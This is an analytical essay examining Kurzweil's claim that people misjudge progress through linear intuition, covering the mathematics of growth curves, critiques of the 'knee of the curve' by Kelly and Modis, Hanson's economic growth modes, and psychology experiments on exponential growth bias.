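# Why the Singularity is hard to see in advance: intuitions about progress, the knee of the curve and forecasting errors

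## What is claimed and the kinds of growth it concerns

The technological Singularity is a supposed future period in which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes so fast that it transforms human life. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation from the 1950s in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same again. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for such an event in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later built a general theory of technological history around it. According to AI Impacts'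 *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil dates the Singularity to around 2045.

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "Singularity", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that people fail to see what is coming because their intuitions about change are linear.

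### The intuitive linear view

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) and *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) contrast an "intuitive linear" view of history with a "historical exponential" one. On the linear view, each future year will bring roughly as much progress as the past year did. On the exponential view, the amount of progress per year keeps doubling, at present about once a decade. Kurzweil says that people readily agree that change is accelerating but forecast as though it were not. He does not think that anyone defends the linear view as a theory.

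He gives two reasons for this. Recent experience dominates memory, so people adapt to each new pace and take it for the normal one. Also, a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. For example, if a quantity doubles every ten years, a straight line drawn at its present slope is about 0.2 percent too low after one year, which nobody would notice. The line is 15 percent too low after ten years, and too low by a factor of about 130 after a hundred years.

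Kurzweil's favourite illustration is a debate in which a Nobel laureate dismissed worries about self-replicating nanotechnology because it was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but said that the rate was doubling every decade, so it would take 25. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the codiscoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat freely without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought five to ten years more likely.

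Kurzweil bases these replies on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up, and that success attracts money, which speeds it up further. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but then another takes over. Kurzweil counts the integrated circuit as the fifth method to have sustained the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He also applies the law to biological evolution, but his inference that people misjudge progress because it accelerates is more relevant here.

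### Four shapes of growth

The argument depends on differences between growth curves, and one equation from Sandberg's survey covers three of them:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the growing quantity, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a positive constant, and φ sets how strongly that speed depends on X. If φ is 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. If φ is 1, the speed is proportional to X and growth is exponential, meaning that X grows by the same percentage in every period. If φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage rises over time and the formula makes X infinite at a finite date.

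The S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling K. Its equation is X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a constant. While X is small, K − X hardly changes and growth is almost exponential. As X nears K, K − X shrinks and growth slows towards zero. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

In the table all four quantities start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

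| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | infinite |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | – |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | 9.4 | – |

The exponential column has a constant doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives a good approximation of the doubling time in years, so a quantity growing 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The S-curve passes its inflection point in about year 27.

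A logarithmic scale is an axis on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears on it as a straight line. Kurzweil's example is the Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years of the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years of the 1990s. Both increases are fourfold, so they have the same height on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis the second is a thousand times as high as the first. Only the second attracted public notice. Kurzweil calls the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve".

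Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, and that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. For computing he claims a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year around 2001. Such a curve still has a finite value at every date. Sandberg points out that this result depends on Kurzweil's assumption that spending on computers grows at a steady rate, independent of knowledge. If greater knowledge also raised spending, growth would be hyperbolic and become infinite at a finite date.

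Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with the function y = 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero, but he says that real growth rates will stay finite and only look infinite to unenhanced humans. The objection that nothing physical can become infinite therefore doesn't refute him. A better objection comes from the physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used. Modis holds that the supposed exponential is the middle of an S-curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this dispute and reports Kurzweil's reply that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

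Hyperbolic curves have a poor record as forecasts. Sandberg notes that world population fitted one well until about 1970 and then fell below it. The historian Henry Adams also assumed that progress would accelerate rather than continue at a steady rate. In work that Fisher and Severini trace back to 1904, he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

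### Twenty thousand years in one century

Kurzweil's most famous number is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Call that rate 1. If it doubles every decade, it stands at 2 in 2010, at 4 in 2020 and at 1,024 in 2100. His total comes out if one counts every decade at the rate reached at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same rule gives a century of progress in 25 years (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100) and, run backwards, about twenty years for the whole 20th century. It is a generous rule, because the rate is lower than its closing value for all but the last moment of each decade. Counting each decade at its opening rate would give 10,230 years. With continuous compounding the sum is

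(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

and the Nobel laureate's century of work takes about thirty years instead of 25. None of this does Kurzweil much harm. The 21st century still brings 1,024 times as much progress as the 20th, whichever way one counts.

The total is far more sensitive to how long the doubling lasts. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, puts 10,000 years of progress in the first ninety years of the century and another 10,000 in the last ten. If the doubling stopped in 2050 and the rate then held steady at 32, Kurzweil's rule would give 2,220 years of progress for the century, about a ninth of his figure.

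Kurzweil also writes that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. These numbers do not quite fit a ten-year doubling, which gives about 12.5 and 6.6 years with continuous compounding. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his book, complains that such reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. He is right about the literal reading, because if each step took half as long as the one before, the steps would add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on) and progress would be infinite in 2028. But that is hyperbolic growth, whereas under a steady ten-year doubling the third step takes 4.5 years, well over half as long as the second, and progress never becomes infinite.

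### What a year of progress would measure

The arithmetic is sound enough if we accept the doubling, but it is unclear what is doubling. The sum is meaningful only if progress comes in units that can be added up, and if a unit is worth the same in 1900, 2000 and 2100.

Kurzweil measures progress in paradigm shifts, which are fundamental changes in technical method. He plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily. Modis had collected such turning points from many sources and found that an S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the data and, according to Sandberg, concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Sandberg doubts that such lists can support this conclusion, because records are fuller for recent times, recent events seem more dramatic, and it is easy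 to pick milestones that suit one's expectations. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists by different compilers show the same acceleration. This agreement would help his case if the compilers' errors were independent, but they all looked back from roughly the same present.

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tests the claim against ordinary intuitions. It argues that a ten-year doubling implies that the decade from 1992 to 2002 brought as much progress as all the time from 1,000,000 B.C. to 1992. This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who thinks the doubling time was longer in the distant past, which would leave more progress in the earlier ages. But he does apply the ten-year doubling to the 20th century, so he is committed to saying that the 1990s achieved as much as the nine decades before them, which had brought the aeroplane, antibiotics,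 nuclear power and the computer.

Even with a measurable quantity, such as computing speed per dollar, "progress" is ambiguous. If the speed doubles every year, each year's gain in calculations per second is twice the previous year's, but the number of doublings per year stays constant. Someone who expects computers to improve "at today's rate" might mean either measure, and makes the mistake Kurzweil describes only if they expect the same gain in calculations per second every year.

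Fisher and Severini consider productivity, economists' measure of the output obtained from a given input, perhaps the closest available stand-in for progress in general. Productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries over recent decades. They also cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years. That estimate concerns results per unit of research effort, so the flow of results can hold steady if effort grows fast enough. Neither measure shows anything like a general doubling every decade.

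The figure of 20,000 years is therefore calculated correctly, but its unit is undefined. The claim that people misjudge progress may still be right, but it has to be tested on defined quantities, such as the price of a device, the number of machines in use, or the year in which a stated task first succeeds.

### Vinge's barrier

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) makes a similar-sounding but different claim, that technology will soon produce minds greater than human ones, through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Such minds would drive progress faster than people can, and that progress would include still greater minds, created on a still shorter timescale. Vinge compares this step to the one from animals to humans and expects it to be as large. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run through possibilities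 in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. At that point, he writes, "our models must be discarded", because they were built for a world in which humans were the cleverest agents. He says science-fiction writers were the first to notice, when they met "an opaque wall across the future".

In the same paper, Vinge writes that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody can model the minds whose choices will determine what happens afterwards, but the timing can still be estimated because it depends on what comes before the event, such as chips, budgets and human engineers, where the old models still hold.

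Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he knew the forecast could fail. Some researchers thought that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress might then level off before anything "woke up". Better measurements could reduce this ordinary engineering uncertainty. He also expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers involved, though a forecast could still get the decade right.

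Kurzweil borrows the image of an event horizon but thinks people can still say meaningful things about life beyond it. The barrier to prediction that Vinge describes, if it exists, is a separate problem from linear thinking. It would limit even a forecaster who understood compound growth perfectly, and a forecaster who expected linear progress would get the date wrong even without it.

### Two questions for the evidence

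Kurzweil argues that people miss the Singularity because they underestimate future progress, and that they underestimate it because they expect the current rate to continue. His own examples do not always support both claims. According to his 2001 essay, critics said the Human Genome Project would take thousands of years at the speed of the time, which is a linear expectation. In his 2005 book, however, biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome expected the whole to take a century or more. At a constant rate it would have taken ten thousand years, so those who said a century had already allowed for a hundredfold speed-up. They were too pessimistic, but not because they assumed a constant rate.

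Kurzweil mentions other sources of error. Scientists absorbed in current difficulties overlook the better tools they will have later, and people expect too much in the short term because they leave out necessary details. Investors in the Internet bubble of the late 1990s recognised an exponential trend but paid for far more growth than it could deliver. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century. Vinge gave calendar years for his own forecast because the writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years.

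Do people generally underestimate technological progress? When they do, is it because they expect it to continue at its present pace?

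## Why an exponential curve has no knee

A pure exponential curve has no knee, meaning a point where a nearly flat line bends upwards. Kurzweil, however, labels one on a chart in his 2005 book and uses the curve's shape to explain part of people's surprise. He writes that exponential growth is almost imperceptible at the start and turns "explosive" beyond the knee. He thought the rate of paradigm shifts and the capacity of information technology were just then reaching it. If the curve had a knee, people living before it would have had little to notice, and the years after it would differ in kind from the years before.

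### Every stretch has the same shape

Suppose a quantity starts at A and doubles every T years. After t years it has reached

X(t) = A × 2^(t/T)

and a further s years later it has reached

X(t + s) = 2^(s/T) × X(t)

If a curve doubles every T years, moving s years along it multiplies every height by 2^(s/T), whatever the starting date t. For example, the factor is 8 if s is three doubling times. Any ten years of the curve therefore have the same shape as any other ten years once the heights are rescaled, and without numbers on the axes nobody could tell them apart. If one stretch had a knee in the middle, every other stretch of the same length would have one there too, so no single date could be *the* knee. A logarithmic scale makes this easy to see, because the exponential becomes a straight line.

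### Where a plot puts the bend

Anyone who draws an exponential on ordinary axes sees a bend all the same. Its position depends on how people draw plots: the time axis covers the whole record, and the vertical axis stops at the latest value. Take a square plot that covers N doublings, and let u be the fraction of the way across and y the fraction of the way up. The drawn curve is

y = e^(k(u − 1)), where k = N ln 2

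and its slope is p = ky. Curvature, the usual measure of how sharply a line bends, works out here as

kp / (1 + p²)^(3/2)

The curvature is largest where the slope p is 1/√2, an angle of about 35 degrees. Since p = ky, the sharpest bend is log₂(k√2) doublings before the right-hand edge of the plot. With ten doublings on the plot, the bend is 3.3 doublings before the edge, or 67 percent of the way across. With twenty, it is 4.3 doublings before the edge, or 79 percent of the way across. Making the record twice as long always moves the bend only one doubling further from the edge.

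Suppose that something has doubled every ten years since 1800, and that three people plot it from 1800 up to their own day.

| Year of the plot | Doublings shown | Year of the sharpest bend | Height of the bend, as a share of the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10 | 1867 | 10% |
| 2000 | 20 | 1957 | 5% |
| 2100 | 30 | 2051 | 3% |

All three would say that growth took off within the last fifty years. On the plot drawn in 2000, the whole 19th century lies within the bottom thousandth of the picture, including the bend that looked striking in 1900.

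The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection to Kurzweil in his 2006 Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He shows plots by Philip Winston in which a curve seems to go vertical thirty years from now. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the part that looked vertical looks flat, and a new part looks vertical. Kelly concludes that the Singularity is a "phantom" that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential, and that Benjamin Franklin would have seen it arriving in 1800.

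Kelly also relies on an extended version of Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones, on which the Singularity seems to be happening now. Kurzweil rightly calls the extension "utterly invalid". The chart counts time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, which never reaches zero, so the present can't appear on it. But the argument about ordinary exponentials doesn't depend on that chart. A recent knee in the data shows only that the data are roughly exponential and that the plot ends today.

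### Thresholds and the pond

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agrees that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argues that smooth growth becomes explosive in its effects once it reaches "transformative levels". He returns to the Internet, whose early doublings interested only a few thousand scientists, while the same number of doublings ten years later changed the world. I think this is the best defence of the knee, because rescaling the plot doesn't change the level at which a technology starts to matter to people.

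The 2005 book illustrates the idea with a lake. The owner stays at home for months to watch the lily pads, which double every few days but never seem to spread. With less than 1 percent of the lake covered, he goes on holiday, and he returns a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish. A plant that doubles daily and fills a 1,000-square-metre pond on day 30 would start as about one square millimetre of leaf. It would cover 0.8 percent of the pond on day 23, an eighth on day 27 and half on day 29. Growing from 1 percent to full cover takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, which is less than a week. An owner who looks once a week could therefore find a nearly clear pond on one visit and a full one on the next, even though the plant doubled every day from the start.

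On day 23 the plant has just gained 0.39 percentage points in a day. A linear forecast at that pace gives another 254 days to fill the pond, but the plant needs only seven. The owner in Kurzweil's story sees small patches that do not seem to grow and stops watching, so he isn't obviously making a linear forecast. Better measurement would have helped him as much as a better intuition about growth.

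The threshold defence also requires a forecaster to know the threshold. If a quantity doubles every T years, now stands at X and starts to matter at L, it reaches L in T × log₂(L/X) years. A tenfold mistake about L shifts the date by 3.3 doubling times. That is 3.3 years for something that doubles every year, as Kurzweil says computing does, but 33 years for something that doubles every decade, as he says the rate of paradigm shifts does. He puts the hardware needed to simulate a human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At one doubling a year, that hundredfold range shifts the date by less than seven years, so a rough threshold can still give a useful date when growth is fast. He names no threshold for paradigm shifts, so the "knee" in their rate has no date that anyone could check.

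### Modis puts the knee near the ceiling

The plant in the pond becomes noticeable only when it has a few doublings left, because the pond's area is limited. Modis (2012) generalizes this point in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He agrees that exponentials have no knees, but argues that if the growth is really the early part of an S-curve, Kurzweil's knee could be the point where the S-curve visibly starts to fall below the exponential it had been following.

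When an S-curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − f). At 13 percent of the ceiling, with the ceiling about seven times the current level, the exponential is 15 percent too high. Modis expects most readers to agree that nobody could then confuse the two curves. He also sets a lower limit of about a tenth of the ceiling, arguing that a smaller process cannot have a serious impact on society. He compares such a process to a seedling less than a tenth of the height of the grown tree, which a rabbit can still eat.

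He then places the knee in three real cases:

- For total US oil production he chooses the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. Production to date was then about 7 percent of the fitted ceiling, which leaves a factor of 14.
- For transistors per chip he chooses the time of writing. Gordon Moore, after whom the trend is named, expected three more generations of chips, so at most a factor of 8 remained.
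- For world population he chooses about 1850, at 8 percent of the ceiling.

Modis concludes that growth has only about a factor of ten to go after the knee, far too little for a Singularity.

The divergence between the curves is harder to see than he suggests. At 13 percent of the ceiling, the gap is 15 percent of the current level but only 2 percent of the ceiling, which is small on a plot of the whole S-curve. His lower limit also assumes much of what he wants to prove. Computers had plainly changed society by 2012, so if no technology can do that below a tenth of its ceiling, computing must have been close to its ceiling, which is the point in dispute. In the transistor case, the ceiling was based on an expectation about future chips rather than on a completed slowdown.

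In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that transistors per chip measure only one paradigm. He says the basic measure is calculations per second per dollar, which he thinks physics allows to improve a further trillionfold or more. A trillionfold is about forty doublings, which would put computing's knee, as Modis defines it, some 36 doublings in the future. So Kurzweil cannot adopt this definition and also say that computing was reaching its knee in 2005. The two knees need not coincide, because Kurzweil's depends on what people need from a technology and Modis's on how far the technology can go.

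### Curves that do turn

A simple test for a real turning point is whether the curve bends on a logarithmic plot. Rescaling the quantity only moves the curve up or down on such a plot, so any bend stays at the same date. An S-curve bends because it flattens as it nears its ceiling, and a hyperbolic curve bends because it steepens throughout. A curve that changes from a slower exponential to a faster one also bends.

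The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes all of economic history in this way. He used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. For most of that time nobody recorded output, so the estimates come from population figures. Hanson's preferred model has three "growth modes", each an exponential with its own doubling time: 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. To join an old mode x to a new mode y he uses the formula

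(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is a plain sum. The switch is more abrupt when a is larger. For any a, the growth rate changes fastest when the two modes are equal in size, and that date is a property of the curve. The fit gives a sharp switch to farming around 4900 BC (a = 2.4) and a very slow switch to industry (a = 0.094).

The preferred model's average error is 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which became infinite in 2004. A sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an error of 1.8 percent, but in it industry overtakes the older modes in 1903, rather than in 2020 as in the preferred model. So even a real turning point can be hard to date during the transition. When Hanson refitted the preferred model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry was nearly the same, at 6.4 years, but the date of the turn moved to about 2060.

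The evidence for distinct growth modes is thin. Hanson himself calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the speed-up since about 1800 could reflect continuous acceleration instead of a new mode. A contributor to the debate over *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that Hanson, like almost everyone else in this literature, never systematically addresses how to measure how well a model fits the data.

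Hanson nevertheless estimates that if another transition resembled the earlier ones, the economy's new doubling time would be about two weeks under his preferred model. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he works from the economy's current doubling time of about 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to get "a week to a month", but those figures give three weeks to three months. He adds that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of recent acceleration. In the abstract of the final version of Hanson's paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

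In his worked example, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the annual growth rate by 6 percent, from roughly 4.7 percent to 5 percent. In 2040 the effect is less than a tenth of that, too small to find in economic statistics. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040. A forecaster in 2040 who extended the existing exponential without error would miss this growth almost as completely as one who drew a straight line.

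## Experiments on estimating growth from numbers

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people judge growth by showing them a few values of a growing quantity, or a starting value and a growth rate, and asking for a later value. The answers are usually too low, and researchers call this tendency to underestimate compound growth "exponential growth bias". The quantity in these experiments is well defined, unlike Kurzweil's "progress", and the experimenter knows the right answer. The experiments can also help to distinguish underestimating growth from assuming that it is linear.

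### The pollution index

Willem Wagenaar, a Dutch psychologist then working in Pennsylvania, and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known of these experiments in 1975. Participants saw an index of pollution in the upper air for five successive years:

3, 7, 20, 55, 148

The participants then intuitively predicted the index for the fifth year after the last value shown. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index reaches 22,026 if the pattern holds. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value (about 11,000), and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it (about 2,200).

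These percentages are evidence that people expected too little growth, but only weak evidence that they extended a straight line. Someone who drew a line through the last two values, which rises by 93 a year, would have answered 613 and been among the two-thirds. So would someone who expected the index to compound at the very rapid rate of 70 percent a year and answered 2,100.

Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a formula. Let Y be the last known value, and let the quantity really grow by a factor of e^b each year, where e is about 2.718. A participant's forecast for n years later is then

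Y × (α × e^(βb))^n

β is the share of the true exponent that the participant takes into account, and α is an extra yearly factor that doesn't depend on the growth shown. A perfect forecaster has α = β = 1. For most participants β was about 0.2, and α was typically 1 or a little more. With β = 0.2 and α = 1, five years of growth count as one, and the forecast for the pollution index is about 400, below the straight line's value. With α = 1.1 the forecast is about 650, slightly above that value. On a series this steep, we can therefore infer little from a low answer about how the participant reached it.

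In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed", although researchers increasingly cite it. He treats it as a warning about errors that survive for decades because people trust famous work without checking it, and as a sign that even experienced researchers easily underestimate exponential dynamics.

The rounding in the series matters little, since a participant who kept multiplying by the last ratio, 148/55, would get about 20,900 instead of 22,026. The task's lack of realism is a bigger problem, because no real pollution index could keep multiplying by 2.7 every year for long, and real growth often levels off. Participants who expected a slowdown would have been reasoning sensibly but would have scored as biased. The evidence for the bias therefore has to come from experiments with other tasks.

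### Falling series

In 1977 Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reversed the task by using declining numbers. A growing quantity usually has a shrinking counterpart. As population rises, land per person falls, and as prices rise, a dollar buys less petrol. Their example runs the pollution series backwards, as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and the correct value five years later is 3.

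Thirty-five students in Utrecht worked through 21 falling series. They had 30 seconds for each and were told to rely on intuition rather than formal mathematics. One group predicted the value five years after the last figure "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend", wording that partly addresses the concern about levelling off. The best quarter of this group predicted correctly. The median participant's β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the numbers, compared with about 0.2 for rising series. Only the weakest quarter did no better than people had with rising series.

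The remaining errors are hard to explain by linear thinking. In the example, a line through 1,097 and 403 falls by 694 a year and drops below zero within the first year. Linear forecasters would therefore have overestimated the fall, but most participants underestimated it. Someone with the median values for series of about this size (α = 0.92, β = 0.65) would answer about 10, when the correct answer is 3. The psychologist G. V. Jones had proposed that people fit simple polynomials (curves built from powers such as x² and x³) to growing series, with the straight line as the extreme case. Timmers and Wagenaar point out that the objection to linear thinking applies to any polynomial.

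Falling series were easier because the figures shown had covered most of the distance to the answer, and the answer couldn't go below zero. With rising series, the right answer is so far beyond the data that hardly anyone gets near it. The people who came closest had mostly picked large numbers with little regard for the growth shown. Timmers and Wagenaar compare the rising task to testing people's strength with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which nobody can lift.

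The dispute with Jones continued. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, argued that people apply a constant growth factor but choose one that is too small. Longer series did not improve their estimates. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended this view but admitted that the underestimation was much better documented than the mental process behind it. If Wagenaar and Keren are right, people do compound, and Kurzweil is right that they underestimate exponential growth but wrong about why.

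### An epidemic growing by 26 percent a day

Later experiments often tell participants the growth rate instead of having them work it out from a series. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele ran one online on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the coronavirus had closed Swiss schools and most shops. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) covers the whole experiment, and *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) analyses half of it more closely. The participants were 459 students at Swiss universities, mostly in subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. Students of mathematics and the natural sciences could not take part.

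In the scenario, a country has 974 cases of an infectious disease, and the number grows by either 26 or 9 percent a day. Half the students saw these growth rates, and the other half saw the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Within each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, while others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked all the students not to use calculators and paid them a flat fee.

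| Growth | Cases after 30 days | Median answer | Share answering too low | Days to a million cases | Median answer | Share answering too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% | 80 | 90 | 54% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% | 80 | 80 | 28% |

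At 26 percent a day, the first day adds 253 cases. If every later day also added 253, the total after 30 days would be about 8,600. With compounding, it would be about 999,000. The median answer of 15,000 is a sixty-seventh of the correct total, but nearly twice the linear total.

The bias therefore also appears outside the 1975 design, with a stated growth rate, a different topic and highly educated participants, at a time when newspapers were full of exponential curves. But it depends heavily on the question, since most of the students who read that cases doubled every eight days did not underestimate.

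### How linear is the median answer?

The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff describe a person's belief as a mixture of the correct curve and a straight line. If A is the starting value, r the growth rate and t the time, the believed value is

b(t) = θ × A(1 + r)^t + (1 − θ) × A(1 + rt)

A person with θ = 1 compounds correctly, and one with θ = 0 expects purely linear growth. The median answer of 15,000 corresponds to θ = 0.006, which is more than 99 percent linear on this formula.

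Schonger and Sele restate Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula for a known growth rate as

b(t) = α × A(1 + r)^(βt)

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman use a simpler version in which α is 1. In that version, an answer of 15,000 requires β = 0.39, which is the same as compounding at about 9.5 percent a day instead of 26. The simpler version therefore describes the middle student as compounding at too low a rate, whereas the fuller version describes the same student as an almost pure linear thinker.

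The question about 9 percent growth helps somewhat in choosing. Its median answer of 5,000 corresponds to θ = 0.15. If θ were a fixed trait, that value would give about 157,000 cases at 26 percent a day, ten times the actual median. But β also changes when α is 1, rising to 0.63 at 9 percent growth.

With both parameters free, β = 0.25 and α = 2.7 reproduce the two medians exactly. Two free parameters can always match two numbers, so this proves little, though 0.25 is close to the value of about 0.2 from 1975. An α of 2.7 also implies that the student believes there were 2,600 cases on day zero, which is odd because the student has just read that there were 974. Putting α inside the power, as in the original formula, removes this discrepancy but makes the same correction grow with time.

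Schonger and Sele call all of these "as-if" models, meaning that they are meant to predict people's answers without describing how people reach them. A low θ means that the person's answer was small, but the person may not have pictured a straight line.

### Doubling times and dates

Replacing the growth rate with a doubling time raised the median answer for fast growth from 15,000 to 256,000, probably because ten doublings are manageable mental arithmetic and thirty multiplications by 1.26 are not. If 974 is rounded to 1,000, ten doublings give about a million and eight give exactly 256,000, so the middle student may have stopped two doublings early. For slow growth, the median of 15,000 was slightly too high. It is close to the result of four doublings, but thirty days allow only 3.75 doublings of eight days each.

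Schonger and Sele recommend that people convert growth rates into doubling times themselves by dividing 72, instead of the usual 70, by the percentage rate. For 9 percent this gives eight days, which is almost exactly right. For 26 percent it gives 2.8 days instead of 3, and over a month this small error raises the estimate from one million cases to 1.8 million. The shortcut is less reliable when growth is fast, but the result is still far better than 15,000.

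Asking students when cases would reach a million helped even more. The median answer was 30 days, which is correct. At a constant 253 new cases a day, it would take almost eleven years. Thirty days is also a natural round guess, but for slow growth, where the right answer was 80 days, the medians were 80 and 90, so the students did respond to the rate.

Arithmetic explains part of this improvement. Someone who compounds at 9.5 percent a day instead of 26 underestimates the number of cases by a factor of 67, but overestimates the waiting time by a factor of only 2.5, answering 76 days. The median student did not answer 76 days, however, so the form of the question seems to have changed how people estimated, as well as how large their errors looked.

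Timmers and Wagenaar had found something similar with falling series. Their second group estimated the year in which a series would reach a stated level, and even participants at the boundary of the weakest quarter were off by at most two years. But the correct year was 1980 in all 21 problems, so participants could have done well by always guessing about five years ahead. Schonger and Sele's test is stricter because it uses two growth rates.

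These results count against Kurzweil's explanation more directly than the answers about quantities do, because his best examples, such as the Nobel laureate's estimate of a hundred years, concern dates. If people naturally extended growth in a straight line, questions about dates should have produced enormous errors too. However, students' answers about epidemics may not fully carry over to technology.

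The bias was worse when Schonger and Sele asked students how many cases the country could avoid within 30 days by reducing daily growth from 26 to 9 percent. The right answer is about 986,000. The median answer was 8,600 among students who saw growth rates, 94 percent of whom answered too low, and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times, 87 percent of whom answered too low. Most students gave a figure even smaller than the difference between their own estimates for the two rates. Among those who saw this question first, the answer was 37 percent of that difference with growth rates and 14 percent with doubling times, as estimated by regression.

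That is a problem for anyone trying to judge a change in the speed of technology. Kurzweil's "double exponential" for computing involves such a change, and people may miss most of its effect even if they know that computing grows exponentially.

### Case counts in the real pandemic

Experiments with invented scenarios do not show how people judge growth they are living through. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans online to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, participants underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7 percent, and their averaged guesses rose in almost a straight line. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

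So a misjudged growth rate can produce overestimates and underestimates in the same series. But the study tested what people knew about the recent past, so a participant who remembered one figure from the news and placed the other four near it would also produce a line that was too flat, without having any view about how epidemics grow. Conservatives gave flatter series than liberals, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's playing down of the virus. If they are right, people's estimates reflected the information they had received as well as their intuitions.

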